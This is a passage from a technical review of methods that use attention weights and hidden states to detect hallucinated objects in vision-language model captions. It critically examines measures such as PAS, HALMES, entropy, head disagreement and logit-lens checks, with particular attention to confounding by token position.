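With a single ratio and a fixed threshold, the length effect in the first kind of head hurts detection. The ratio rises late in the caption, which makes late objects seem less likely to be hallucinated, even though they are hallucinated most often. A logistic regression on all heads can instead benefit from the length effect. It can give a negative weight to heads whose ratio mainly tracks length, and so flag objects based on how late they appear. Its AUROC would then rise for a reason that has little to do with attention to the image.

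Output length is a possible confounder in text-only models too. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), a study of long-document summaries, found that hallucinations become more common towards the end and that, in most of the models it tested, attention concentrates on the generated text as the output gets longer. The study treats the second trend as a reason for the first, but since both grow with length, they would correlate even if neither influenced the other.

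### Few tests on vision-language models

Few researchers have run Lookback Lens on models that take images. *MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli and colleagues, 2026) adapted it as a baseline for its own detector of errors in answers to questions about medical images. The paper tested two versions, AttenVisual and AttenFull, whose names suggest that the first uses only attention to the image and the second uses all the attention. On two medical models and three sets of questions about scans, tissue slides and endoscopy images, their AUROC ranged from 67% to 87%. AttenVisual did better in four of the six combinations of model and question set, usually by about a point or less.

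This shows that the method works to some extent outside text, but it gives little evidence about whether the method detects invented objects in captions. Each label applies to a whole answer, and any answer that scored less than perfectly against the reference counted as a hallucination, so missing a tumour counted the same as inventing one.

In *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a ratio similar to the lookback ratio to decide when a model that reasons about pictures should write its reasoning out in words. They divide mean attention per image token by mean attention per text token. They average per token because the text grows while the number of image tokens stays the same. By the argument above, this correction is exact only for a head that scores all tokens equally. Whenever the model switches mode, they also reset the threshold to the ratio's current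 value, which should limit slow drift. A detector for captions could use the same method.

### PAS measures attention to the model's own words

In November 2025, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues proposed a simpler measure than the lookback ratio. It leaves out attention to the image and uses only the attention from an object token to the words the model has already generated, which they call the prelim.

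They found that when an object is hallucinated, the attention a head shifts away from the image goes to the generated words, although it could go harmlessly to the start token. They propose that the model has an alternative operating mode, which it may enter when it can't interpret the image or the image is noisy. In this mode it infers the next object from its own text, and the inference often fails because that text is an incomplete and possibly mistaken account of the image. Attention to the generated words would then indicate that the model is in this mode, while weak attention to the image would be only a symptom.

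The prelim attention score (PAS) of an object token y<sub>k</sub> is

$$PAS(y_k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A^{(\ell,h)}_{k,j}$$

where m is the position of the last input token, H is the number of heads, and A<sub>k,j</sub> is the weight that the object token at position k gives to the earlier token at position j. The inner sum runs over all generated tokens before the object, and the outer sum averages over the heads of one layer ℓ. A higher score means a higher risk. Unlike the lookback ratio, PAS adds up the weights without dividing by the number of words, and there is nothing to train.

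The only free choice in computing PAS is which layer to use. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues compared all layers on COCO, found that the first, layer 0, tended to do best, and made it the default for every model. They connect this with earlier findings that a language model gathers information in its early layers and processes it in later ones. Choosing the layer by its results on the test dataset probably didn't inflate the reported performance, because averaging PAS over all layers gives the same mean AUROC on COCO as layer 0 does, 84.8%.

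They tested PAS on descriptions of 5,000 COCO images and 5,823 images from Pascal VOC.

| AUROC of PAS, layer 0 | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Shikra-7B | 84.5% | 85.3% |

PAS averages 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for SVAR, the next best detector tested. PAS does as well on Shikra, where SVAR performs poorly, as it does on LLaVA. The method of choosing words also makes little difference. On LLaVA, PAS stays between 83.5% and 84.2% whether the model always takes the most likely word or samples at random.

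### Does layer 0 mostly count words?

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also scored object tokens by their attention to each of the other three groups (the start token, the image and the instruction). Tokens with more attention to any of these were less likely to be hallucinated. The AUROCs on COCO, with the sign flipped where needed, are below.

| Attention to | LLaVA, layer 0 | MiniGPT-4, layer 0 | Shikra, layer 0 | Mean, layer 0 | Mean, all layers |
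|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated words | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Instruction | 83.9% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| Image | 84.1% | 85.3% | 77.0% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| Start token | 83.1% | 85.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% | 68.1% |

The gap between 84.8% and 82.1% comes entirely from Shikra. The paper takes it as evidence that attention to the generated words carries more information than attention to the image, but on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 the two signals are 0.1 and 0.3 points apart in layer 0. Attention to the start token, which contains no information about the picture or the caption, does almost as well, and on MiniGPT-4 it does slightly better than attention to the image.

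Hoang-Xuan and colleagues put the success of the instruction tokens down to the constraint that the four shares sum to 1. That is part of the explanation, but it doesn't say what makes the shares move together. The number of words written so far could do so. For one head, let E<sub>start</sub>, E<sub>image</sub> and E<sub>instruction</sub> be the sums of the exponentiated scores in each fixed group, let E be their total, and let e be the average exponentiated score of a generated token. Then

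$$s_{generated} = \frac{n e}{E + n e} \qquad s_{image} = \frac{E_{image}}{E + n e} \qquad s_{start} = \frac{E_{start}}{E + n e}$$

and likewise for the instruction. If e and the three fixed sums were the same for every object word, the share of the generated words would rise with n, and each of the other three would fall with n. All four would put the object tokens in exactly the same order, the order in which they appear in the caption, and would have exactly the same AUROC. LLaVA's range of 83.1% to 84.2% is close to that. The shift in attention could be tiny and the result would be the same, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

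The near-equal AUROCs show that one quantity, the size of ne relative to E, accounts for most of what the four scores detect in layer 0 of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They don't prove that the ranking is by length, because that quantity could vary for other reasons. Some object words may attract more attention to text wherever they occur, or the key vectors of the image tokens may match the word "bench" better when the image contains a bench. A repeated word might also attend to its own earlier mention.

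Layer 0 is harder to explain with the operating-mode account. The first-layer query at the object word's position depends only on the word and its position, so it is identical for every caption that has "bench" as its fiftieth token. The model may well have been ignoring the image when it chose "bench", but the query cannot contain any information about that. Two such captions differ only in the image patches and earlier words that the query is compared with.

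Attention averaged over all layers is better evidence for their view. With this average, the score for the start token drops to 68.1% and the score for the image to 78.7%, while the score for the generated words stays at 84.8%, so the four scores are no longer interchangeable. They also replaced the image with others, and this test, which doesn't use attention, separates real from hallucinated objects too. Still, in every layer the sum over generated words has more terms late in a caption, so it could keep tracking length when the other groups no longer do.

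One check would be to score each object token by its position in the caption alone and see how much higher PAS's AUROC is. Another would be to compare only words at similar positions. The main paper does neither. Zohrabi and colleagues looked at the first mention of each object and found that attention to the image in the first ten layers hardly differs between real and hallucinated objects, though it falls quickly as the caption proceeds. This gives some reason to worry that PAS may partly reflect position.

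### Sums and means point in opposite directions

*AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) also directly contradicts the claim that attention to the model's own words is a bad sign. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 10,000 COCO images and collected 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object tokens. In layers 5–18, attention to the generated text was typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for real objects as for hallucinated ones. Attention to the image was also higher for real objects, but only 1 to 1.5 times as high.

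Most of the conflict may arise because Zhong and colleagues divide by the number of generated words and PAS does not. Suppose a real object appears after 30 generated tokens, with an average attention weight of 0.004 on each, and a hallucinated one appears after 80, with an average of 0.002. The real object has twice the mean, but its sum is 0.12, against 0.16 for the hallucinated one. Detectors based on the sum and on the mean would then both work, but with opposite signs. If the total share of attention stayed constant, the mean would fall as the caption grew, so hallucinated objects would have lower means simply because they come later. Zhong and colleagues also read the weights at the position where the model predicts the object, which PAS does not.

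Zhong and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that the generated text helps the model. They think the image tokens contain much that is irrelevant to the request, in a form somewhat unfamiliar to the language model, whereas the words already generated summarize the image in a form the model is used to. During generation, they then raised a layer's attention to the generated text whenever its mean fell below a threshold set between the averages for hallucinated and real objects. On LLaVA-1.5, this cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 35.8% and the share of objects that were hallucinated by 37.1%, both relative to the model's normal output.

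So one method treats strong attention to the model's own words as a warning sign, while the other intervenes when that attention is weak. The intervention's success counts against the idea that relying on earlier text is harmful in itself. Earlier words in a caption are mostly correct and may carry real information about the image. But the success doesn't show that low mean attention is a good detector, because the mean tends to be low late in a caption, where hallucinations are common anyway, and the method may intervene mostly there.

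### HALMES looks at the words before the noun

All these detectors assess an object word when it appears or immediately before. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine the whole stretch of text leading up to the word, because they think attention goes wrong gradually and they want a warning early enough to act on. They use contrastive decoding to correct the model, running it a second time on a distorted image or prompt and lowering the scores of the words that the distorted input favours. This can spoil correct captions if applied at every step, so HALMES is meant to switch it on only where the risk is high.

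At each generated token, HALMES records five attention features:

- the VAR of every head in every layer, which makes 1,152 values in a model with 36 layers of 32 heads
- mean attention per prompt token
- mean attention per generated token
- the text-visual ratio, which divides mean attention per generated token by the average share of attention on the image
- the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they are spread.

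That gives 1,156 numbers per token. For each number, Hu and colleagues compute five statistics over the stretch of tokens before the noun: the mean, the mean over the last five tokens, the standard deviation, the trend and the maximum. A small neural network turns the resulting 5,780 inputs into a risk score.

The text-visual ratio is meant to capture the balance between attention to the generated words and attention to the image, but it divides the mean attention per generated token by the total attention to the image. This makes it inversely proportional to the length of the text when the balance stays the same. In the earlier example, with 0.30 of the attention on the image and 0.20 on the generated words, the ratio is 0.02/0.30 = 0.067 after 10 tokens and 0.005/0.30 = 0.017 after 40.

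Hu and colleagues found that the text-visual ratio, attention per generated token and attention per prompt token were all lower shortly before a hallucinated noun than before a real one, while the entropy was higher. They conclude that the model relies less on the prompt and on its own text just before it hallucinates. Their result has the same sign as that of Zhong and colleagues and the opposite sign to PAS, and it too would be expected if hallucinated nouns simply came later in the response. Attention to the image was lower before hallucinated nouns in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep ones, which doesn't fit Jiang and colleagues' account of LLaVA's middle layers.

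Hu and colleagues built their dataset in a way that makes the position problem worse. They generated descriptions of 5,000 COCO images, labelled the nouns with CHAIR, and discarded every real noun that came after the first hallucinated one in the same caption, on the grounds that the model's output might already have become unreliable. If a caption names a dog, a bench, a ball and a car in that order, and only the bench is absent from the image, the dataset keeps only the dog and the bench. In every caption with a hallucination, the remaining real nouns all come before the hallucinated ones, so within that caption a detector that only counted words would separate the two perfectly. Only captions without hallucinations contribute real nouns from late in the text.

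| Model | AUROC | Hallucinated nouns caught | Real nouns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 86.4% | 12.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 87.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 82.4% | 19.1% |

These are high figures on recent models, and the third model uses a different attention design that mixes full attention with a kind that needs less computation. The accuracies Hu and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 match these rates only if the test sets contain about as many hallucinated nouns as real ones. In captions where 84% of object words are real, the Qwen3-VL detector's warnings would be right about 56% of the time. Hu and colleagues split the data by label and don't mention keeping nouns from the same caption together, although the stretch of caption before a later noun can contain the stretch before an earlier one. They also don't describe a test set separate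 from the validation set they used to select the network.

An ablation removed the detector's features one at a time to test how much each mattered. Without VAR, the AUROC fell to 78.9% on Qwen3-VL and 81.7% on InternVL3.5. Removing any one of the other four features lowered the AUROC by about 2 to 3 points. For Qwen3-VL, though, the ablations and the full detector seem to have been scored on different test sets, so their results aren't directly comparable. The ablation percentages fit a test set with 225 nouns of each kind, while the full detector's percentages don't fit that size but do fit 147 of each kind.

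Removing the text-visual ratio lowers performance by 3.4 points on Qwen3-VL and 2.4 on InternVL3.5, while removing attention per generated token lowers it by about 2.5 on each. The drops from removing the ratio are odd because, at each token, the ratio is a quotient of two quantities that the remaining features already contain, so removing it takes away almost no information. Either the network benefits from being given the ratio directly, or differences of this size are largely chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that comparing attention to the text with attention to the image adds something to measuring each separately.

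A network trained on one model was also much less useful on the other. Its AUROC was 85.7% when trained on Qwen3-VL and tested on InternVL3.5, and 80.0% in the other direction. In both cases it wrongly flagged about a third of the real nouns as hallucinated.

HALMES turned contrastive decoding on at roughly 70% of steps, which is not very selective, but the timing did seem to help. Averaged over five contrastive methods on 100 COCO images, the share of objects in the captions that were hallucinated was 12.3% with HALMES, 13.1% with contrastive decoding at every step, and 14.6% with contrastive decoding switched on at random for 70% of steps. Hu and colleagues also tried a fixed cycle of ten steps, which did no better than random switching. They did not try using contrastive decoding only for the last 70% of each caption, which would show whether the attention features add anything beyond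 the caption's length so far.

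## The case for looking at where attention lands and what those patches contain

SVAR and PAS add up attention weights over a group of tokens, and the lookback ratio averages them. If one head gives 12% of its attention to the patches that show a bench and another gives 12% to scattered patches of grass, all three measures treat the two heads alike. Several papers from 2026 argue that this is a flaw because a model can attend to the image as much for a hallucinated object as for a real one. In their view, the difference lies in which patches get the attention and what the model has encoded there.

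### Null results on the amount of attention

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 randomly chosen COCO images and used CHAIR to sort the object words into real and hallucinated ones. In layers 3–19, object words attended mostly to text. In layers 20–27, attention to the image rose and became dominant. Average attention to the image over these eight layers did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects.

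The paper gives no token counts or significance test for this comparison. Based on Jiang and colleagues' data, 500 descriptions would contain about 1,100 real and 460 hallucinated object tokens. If the tokens were independent, a sample of that size would be enough to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations 80% of the time. A gap as large as the 0.9 standard deviations that Jiang and colleagues found in layers 5–18 would almost certainly have been detected.

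The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* extends the comparison to LLaVA-1.5-13B (layers 22–29), Shikra-7B (layers 19–29) and Qwen2-VL-7B (layers 15–28). It reports no statistically significant difference for any of the four models, again without stating the test or the number of tokens.

This conflicts less with SVAR than it seems to. Wang and colleagues' layers 20–27 are the layers 19–26 that Jiang and colleagues call semantic refinement, because Wang and colleagues count from 1 and Jiang and colleagues count from 0. SVAR relies on a gap in earlier layers. An equal average can also hide differences between heads. Jiang and colleagues' network reached an AUROC of 87% on the separate heads of these layers, so some of the heads probably do differ between real and hallucinated objects.

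The supplement also describes the attention curves of real and hallucinated objects as highly similar in general, which does contradict Jiang and colleagues. But its plots have an axis from 0 to 1, on which a gap as small as the one in layers 5–18 (3 percentage points) is hard to see. The amount of attention also predicted hallucination in Wang and colleagues' own detection test, where SVAR over layers 5–18 caught 72% of hallucinated objects with a precision of 65%. If half the objects in that test were hallucinated, these figures correspond to an AUROC of about 73%, close to the 74% that Jiang and colleagues measured. If fewer were hallucinated, the AUROC would be higher.

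Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, compared the total attention to image tokens in hallucinated and faithful outputs. They found no statistically significant drop in hallucinated outputs, and the two distributions largely overlapped. The introduction states this result without giving a sample size or naming a test. A signal can also still be useful when the distributions overlap heavily. Two bell curves 0.9 standard deviations apart, the distance Jiang and colleagues found for SVAR, share about 65% of their area.

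However, in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged VAR over all layers and found that hallucinations were markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the lowest VAR than among the rest. Hallucinated words also tended to come late in the response, when attention to the image had declined for all words.

The null results give good reason to doubt that a hallucination always involves weak attention to the image, particularly in the layers where the model seems to choose the word. They don't show that the amount of attention is useless for detection.

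### Entropy measures how widely attention spreads

To separate where attention lands from how much there is, we can divide the weight A<sub>i</sub> on each image token by VAR, so that the resulting shares p<sub>i</sub> sum to 1. Their entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i \qquad p_i = \frac{A_i}{VAR}$$

It is 0 if one image token gets all the attention to the image, and ln n if all n tokens get the same share. The table below shows four cases for an image with four patches.

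| Attention weights on the patches | VAR | Entropy of the shares | Entropy of the raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.34, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.92 |

SVAR can't distinguish the first row from the second, but the entropy of the shares more than doubles. The last column applies the same formula to the weights without dividing by VAR, as Li, Liu and colleagues do. This mixes the amount of attention with its spread:

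$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \ln A_i = VAR \cdot \mathcal{H}(p) - VAR \ln VAR$$

Focused attention with a VAR of 0.40 therefore gets the same value, 0.60, as evenly spread attention with a VAR of 0.20.

Li, Liu and colleagues, working mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B and a random sample of COCO images, found higher entropy for hallucinated words than for real ones (p < 0.01). Differences in VAR probably don't explain this. The entropy of the raw weights rises with VAR unless attention is extremely concentrated, and they found lower VAR for hallucinated words. The lower VAR alone would have reduced the entropy, so attention must have spread more widely to raise it.

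The p-value doesn't measure how well entropy separates the two groups. Real words formed a single peak, mostly at low entropy, while hallucinated words formed two peaks and a long tail. This suggests that there are at least two kinds of hallucinated words, which a single threshold would handle badly.

Li, Liu and colleagues also compared peak and average attention scores before the softmax. On two models, the difference between the highest score on any text token and the highest on any image token detected hallucinations better than the difference between the average text and image scores. This fits the idea that strong attention to one place is more informative than total attention.

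Yu and colleagues do divide by the total, so their entropy measures only the spread. They combine it with attention to the system instruction, the fixed text that tells the model how to behave, because they think that some heads stop using the image and fall back on this text when the model hallucinates. For each head, the risk score is

$$S = m_{system} \cdot \mathcal{H}(p)$$

where m<sub>system</sub> is the head's total attention to the system instruction. They measure both factors at the last token of the prompt and at the token just before the predicted word. Added up over heads, with weights for how much each head contributes to the output, the score separated hallucinated outputs from faithful ones with an AUROC of 82%. This is a good result, but it is not a result for entropy alone. The first factor is an amount of attention, and the more of it goes to the system instruction, the less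 is left for the image and the generated words.

### Heads that attend to different objects

Attention averaged over heads can look scattered either because each head spreads its attention widely or because each focuses sharply on a different place. Jiang and colleagues observed that heads attend to different objects during a hallucination, which fits the second explanation. For example, when a model is about to write "microwave" in a description of a kitchen that has none, one head might focus sharply on the oven, another on a cupboard and a third on an air vent.

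Li, Liu and colleagues measure this disagreement as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each head's shares and the mean over all H heads:

$$D = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{(h)} \ln \frac{p_i^{(h)}}{\bar{p}_i}$$

D is 0 when all heads distribute their attention over the image in the same way. It relates to entropy through an identity:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathcal{H}(p^{(h)}) + D$$

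If one head puts all its image attention on patch 1 and another puts all of it on patch 4, their mean attention is split equally between the two patches and has an entropy of 0.69. All of that entropy comes from disagreement between the heads, because each head's own entropy is 0. If both heads instead split their attention equally between patches 1 and 4, the mean and its entropy are the same, but the disagreement D is 0. Entropy computed after averaging over heads, as in most of this work, doesn't distinguish these cases.

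Li, Liu and colleagues grouped words by D, averaged over layers. The share of hallucinated words rose with D. The model's uncertainty about which word to write, measured by the entropy of its output probabilities, also rose with D, for both real and hallucinated words. Disagreement between heads may partly indicate that the model is unsure, which the output probabilities already show more directly. Comparing real and hallucinated words the model was equally confident about would show whether D adds any information beyond the model's confidence.

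They also offer a theoretical explanation. For a simplified transformer, they derive an upper bound on a measure of complexity that limits how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. For a given average over heads, the bound is lowest when every head has the same limit on the size of its weight matrices. This explains little about hallucinated words, because the size of those matrices is fixed after training, whereas D changes from word to word. Heads with equally large weights can also attend to different objects.

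### Patch-level dispersion and alignment

Nguyen and colleagues designed two scores that work with individual patches, one based on attention and the other on hidden states. For the first, they average the attention weights over the heads of a layer and keep the 10% of patches with the highest weights, which is 58 of LLaVA's 576. They join neighbouring patches, including diagonal neighbours, into blobs and drop very small blobs, which may be attention sinks. The attention dispersion score (ADS) is then

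$$ADS = (1 - m) \cdot \frac{\mathcal{H}_{background}}{\ln n}$$

Here m is the total attention on the remaining blobs, and the entropy is calculated from the attention shares of the other 90% of patches. The score is supposed to be low when attention forms compact blobs and high when it scatters.

ADS still depends on the amount of attention, because m adds up raw weights and can't exceed VAR. In the middle layers of LLaVA, where the image gets about 12% of the attention, the factor 1 − m can only vary between about 0.88 and 1, so most of the variation in the score comes from the background entropy. But that entropy is the same whether the background gets 10% of the attention or 0.1%. A word that puts 0.119 of its attention on a single blob and spreads another 0.001 evenly over the background scores 0.87. A word that puts only 0.02 on blobs and has an uneven background whose entropy is 85%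 of ln n scores 0.83. ADS therefore rates the first word as more scattered, even though nearly all of its image attention is on one blob.

The second score, cross-modal grounding consistency (CGC), uses no attention weights. It compares the hidden state h of the object word with the hidden state v<sub>i</sub> of every patch in the same layer, and averages the k highest cosine similarities:

$$CGC = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in T} \frac{h \cdot v_i}{\|h\| \, \|v_i\|}$$

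T contains the 5% of patches most similar to the word, or about 29 patches in LLaVA. If the picture shows a television but no table, some patches should closely resemble the word "television", and all patches should resemble "table" only weakly.

To test the scores, Nguyen and colleagues had three models describe 4,000 COCO images. The researchers set aside 10% of the images for testing. GPT-4o labelled the object words, using the image, the human captions and COCO's list of objects. Each classifier received one value per layer for every score it used.

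| AUROC | ADS | CGC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 90% | 93% | 94% |

Both scores work well, and the one that doesn't use attention does about as well as the one that does. The gain from combining them on LLaVA is uncertain, because the best classifier with both scores reached only 88% in the paper's main comparison. The exact cut-offs matter little. On LLaVA, the AUROC varied by about 4 points as the share of patches counted as foreground ranged from 5% to 30%.

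Nguyen and colleagues' results for LLaVA don't support their view that the middle layers, around 12–24, are the most informative. ADS from layers 6–12 alone had an AUROC of 72.4%, compared with 69.2% for layers 13–18, 68.3% for layers 19–24 and 64.6% for the last layers. With all layers together, the AUROC was 85.8%. Either weak signals from different depths add up to a strong one, or much of the signal is in the first few layers, the only ones they didn't test separately. Attention in those layers can hardly reflect a search for an object.

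Studies also differ on whether hallucinated words draw scattered attention. Wang and colleagues found that in layers 20–27 of LLaVA, attention converged on specific regions for hallucinated objects as well as real ones. Their evidence is a set of heat maps for selected words, such as a "bowl" that wasn't in the picture. Nguyen and colleagues and Li, Liu and colleagues report statistics over many words, so the claim that attention is more scattered on average for hallucinated words is better supported. But a sizeable minority of hallucinated words could still have sharply focused attention, and a detector based on spread would miss them.

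The two papers also disagree about what causes hallucinations. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that they come mainly from the language side, because the hallucinated words resemble no patch. Wang and colleagues masked the attended patches and attributed about two thirds of hallucinations to confusing regions of the image. A low CGC suggests that the model didn't mistake a particular patch for the object, but hallucinated words have a lower CGC only on average, so this may not hold for many of them.

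### Abrupt changes between neighbouring patches

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, measure how abruptly attention changes from one patch to the next. They arrange the weights on the image tokens in a grid. For every patch, they add the weights of its four neighbours and subtract four times its own weight, counting anything outside the grid as 0. The Laplacian energy of a layer is the size of these differences, averaged over heads:

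$$E = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{j \in N(i)} A_j^{(h)} - 4 A_i^{(h)} \Big)^2}$$

N(i) is the set of neighbours of patch i. Signal processing calls such abrupt changes high-frequency structure.

Their theoretical argument assumes a fixed total amount of attention. If a head attends evenly to one connected region R, differences arise only at its edge, and

$$E^2 \le C \, \frac{|\partial R|}{|R|^2}$$

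where |R| is the number of patches in the region, |∂R| the length of its boundary and C a constant. Splitting the region into K separate pieces lengthens the boundary and raises E² by a factor of at least about √K. Fragmented attention therefore has more energy than coherent attention to a region of the same total area.

The same bound shows why energy alone would be a poor detector. For a square region with side length s, the boundary grows as s and the squared area as s⁴, so E² falls as 1/s³. By this scaling, a real object two patches wide has about 11 times the energy of one ten patches wide, so small real objects could look like hallucinations.

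Energy and entropy can also rank attention patterns in opposite orders. If we arrange the four patches of the earlier example in a square, focused attention with a VAR of 0.20 has an energy of 0.69, while even attention has an energy of 0.20. The even pattern is therefore scattered by entropy but smooth by energy. Energy also doubles when all the weights double. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the score they use combines the shape of attention with its amount, and they justify it with experiments rather than the theory.

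They use the energy to find the layers at which a model's answer goes wrong, not to flag object words. Their main example asks LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat is under the batter's body. The correct answer is no, but the model answers yes with a probability of 58%. Attention to the image stays high as "yes" becomes more probable, and it is highest at the layer that produces the wrong answer. Energy is highest at an intermediate layer, where the probability of "yes" has started to rise, and lowest at a deeper layer, the only one at which "no" is more probable than "yes". This single case shows that a model can be wrong while attending strongly to the image, although the question is about position rather than an absent object.

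One test used questions that a model had answered wrongly in the hallucination part of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in 7.7% of cases, while the layer with the lowest energy favoured it in 43%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every final answer in this set is wrong, so any layer whose answer already matches the final one will score near 0%, while random guessing between yes and no would be right half the time. The 43% shows that the low-energy layer's answer often differs from the final one, but not that the layer has better information about the correct answer.

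A more useful test comes from their method for correcting the model. For each next token, they reduce the final layer's scores z<sub>final</sub> in proportion to those of the layer with the highest energy:

$$\tilde{z} = (1 + \alpha) \, z_{final} - \alpha \, z_{peak}$$

A second correction adds the scores of the lowest-energy layer. Cao and colleagues also tried choosing the layers by amount of attention or by entropy. The table shows hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of COCO images.

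| How the method chooses layers | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50.0% | 15.4% |
| Amount of attention | 48.0% | 12.9% |
| Entropy | 45.6% | 12.1% |
| Energy, first correction only | 47.0% | 12.3% |
| Energy, both corrections | 40.6% | 11.8% |

The energy version with both corrections is clearly the best, and the model still mentions as many of the objects in the picture as before. It's unclear whether the shape of attention explains this advantage, because the number of corrections used in the other versions isn't reported. If they used only the first, then energy with the same single correction is just slightly better than the amount of attention and no better than entropy.

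### Decoding the attended patches

These spatial measures don't capture what the patches show. A model can attend sharply to an oven but write "microwave", and its attention will still look compact and well placed. Wang and colleagues therefore use the logit lens to find which words the attended patches are closest to. Their method, the logit-lens consistency check, has four steps. The settings below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

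1. Choose the object words. For each generated token, the method averages attention to the image over layers 20–27 and keeps the token if the result exceeds 0.15. It then discards everything but nouns, because adjectives such as "red" and numbers such as "two" can also draw a fair amount of attention to the image.
2. Take the three image tokens that get the most attention from the object word in these layers.
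3. Apply the logit lens to the hidden state of each of these image tokens and keep the most probable word.
4. Compare the three decoded words with the object word, using WordNet, a database of English words and how their meanings relate. If at least one decoded word has a similarity above 0.8, the object counts as real. Otherwise it counts as hallucinated.

The lens often returns fragments of words, so the method first lists close synonyms of the object word and accepts a fragment that belongs to any of them. For example, when LLaVA correctly named a suitcase, the attended patches decoded to "suit" and "lug", presumably from "luggage". When it hallucinated a handbag, the attended patches showed folds of clothing and decoded to "bottle". When it hallucinated a microwave, they decoded to "vent", which was in the picture.

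Token order helps the check because image tokens come before the caption and can't attend to it, so nothing the model writes can change what a patch decodes to. If the model names a microwave because it has just mentioned an oven, the earlier mention can affect which patches it attends to, but it can't make any of them decode to "microwave". The check can still fail if the model misinterprets a patch while processing the image, because the patch might then decode to the same wrong word that appears in the caption.

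Wang and colleagues tested the check on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO images, with hallucinated objects as the positive class.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score, from output probabilities | 59.7% | 64.2% | 61.8% |
| Internal confidence | 67.2% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| SVAR | 65.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| Logit-lens consistency check | 78.7% | 79.6% | 79.1% |

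The F1 of 79.1% for the check follows from its precision and recall. The paper prints 79.3%.

The check improves substantially on SVAR and, like SVAR, needs no training. Its false alarm rate depends on the share of hallucinated objects in the test, which the paper doesn't give. If 50% of the objects were hallucinated, the check would wrongly flag about 22% of the real ones. If 30% were, it would wrongly flag about 9%.

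The results depend heavily on the number of patches. With one patch, the check caught 85% of hallucinations, but its precision was 59% because a real object often failed to match the single decoded word. With five, precision rose to 81%, but recall fell to 67% because a hallucinated object was more likely to match one of the patches by chance. Three patches gave the best F1, while two gave 74.8% and four gave 76.1%. The results for three patches match those in the main comparison, so Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen that number using the same data they report. With two or four patches, the check would still beat SVAR, but by less.

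The method's first step still depends on the amount of attention. It excludes from the comparison any object word that gives the image no more than 15% of its attention in layers 20–27. If some hallucinated objects do draw weak attention, the method ignores them.

The check uses attention mainly to choose patches, then uses the hidden states of those patches to judge whether an object is hallucinated. Its success is therefore not evidence that attention weights alone can detect hallucinations. The internal confidence method doesn't use attention to choose patches, so comparing the two methods hints at what attention contributes. But they also differ in the layers they cover and in how they judge a match, so the 11-point gap in F1 could have several causes. Wang and colleagues varied the number of patches but not how they chose them. Running the same word comparison on random patches, or on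 all 576, would show how much the choice matters.

The check also depends on how readable a model's image tokens are. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports an F1 of 76.3% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 71.9% on Shikra-7B and 70.0% on Qwen2-VL-7B. If half the objects were hallucinated, flagging every object would score 67%. In Qwen2-VL, the lens returned meaningful words only in the last one or two layers and mostly unrelated tokens in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the lens with a trained probe for such models, but the check would then lose the advantage of needing no training. They also warn that attention sinks could lead the check to the wrong patches.

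## Does the attention gap survive when token position and repetition are held fixed?

Most comparisons of attention for real and hallucinated objects pool words from all parts of the caption. Zohrabi and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that this pooling produces the gap. Attention to the image declines for every kind of word as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. A hallucinated word could have weak attention to the image only because it appears late in the caption.

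### The decline over a caption

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, measured this decline in eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they described 500 COCO images. They averaged VAR over all heads and layers at every generated token and divided each response into 20 equal parts. From the first part to the last, attention to the image fell by 53% (InternVL3) to 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in seven of the models and by 26% in the eighth, InstructBLIP. In three models that they examined head by head, the decline appeared in nearly all heads, with between 91.1% and 99.5% giving the image less attention in the last fifth of the response than in the first.

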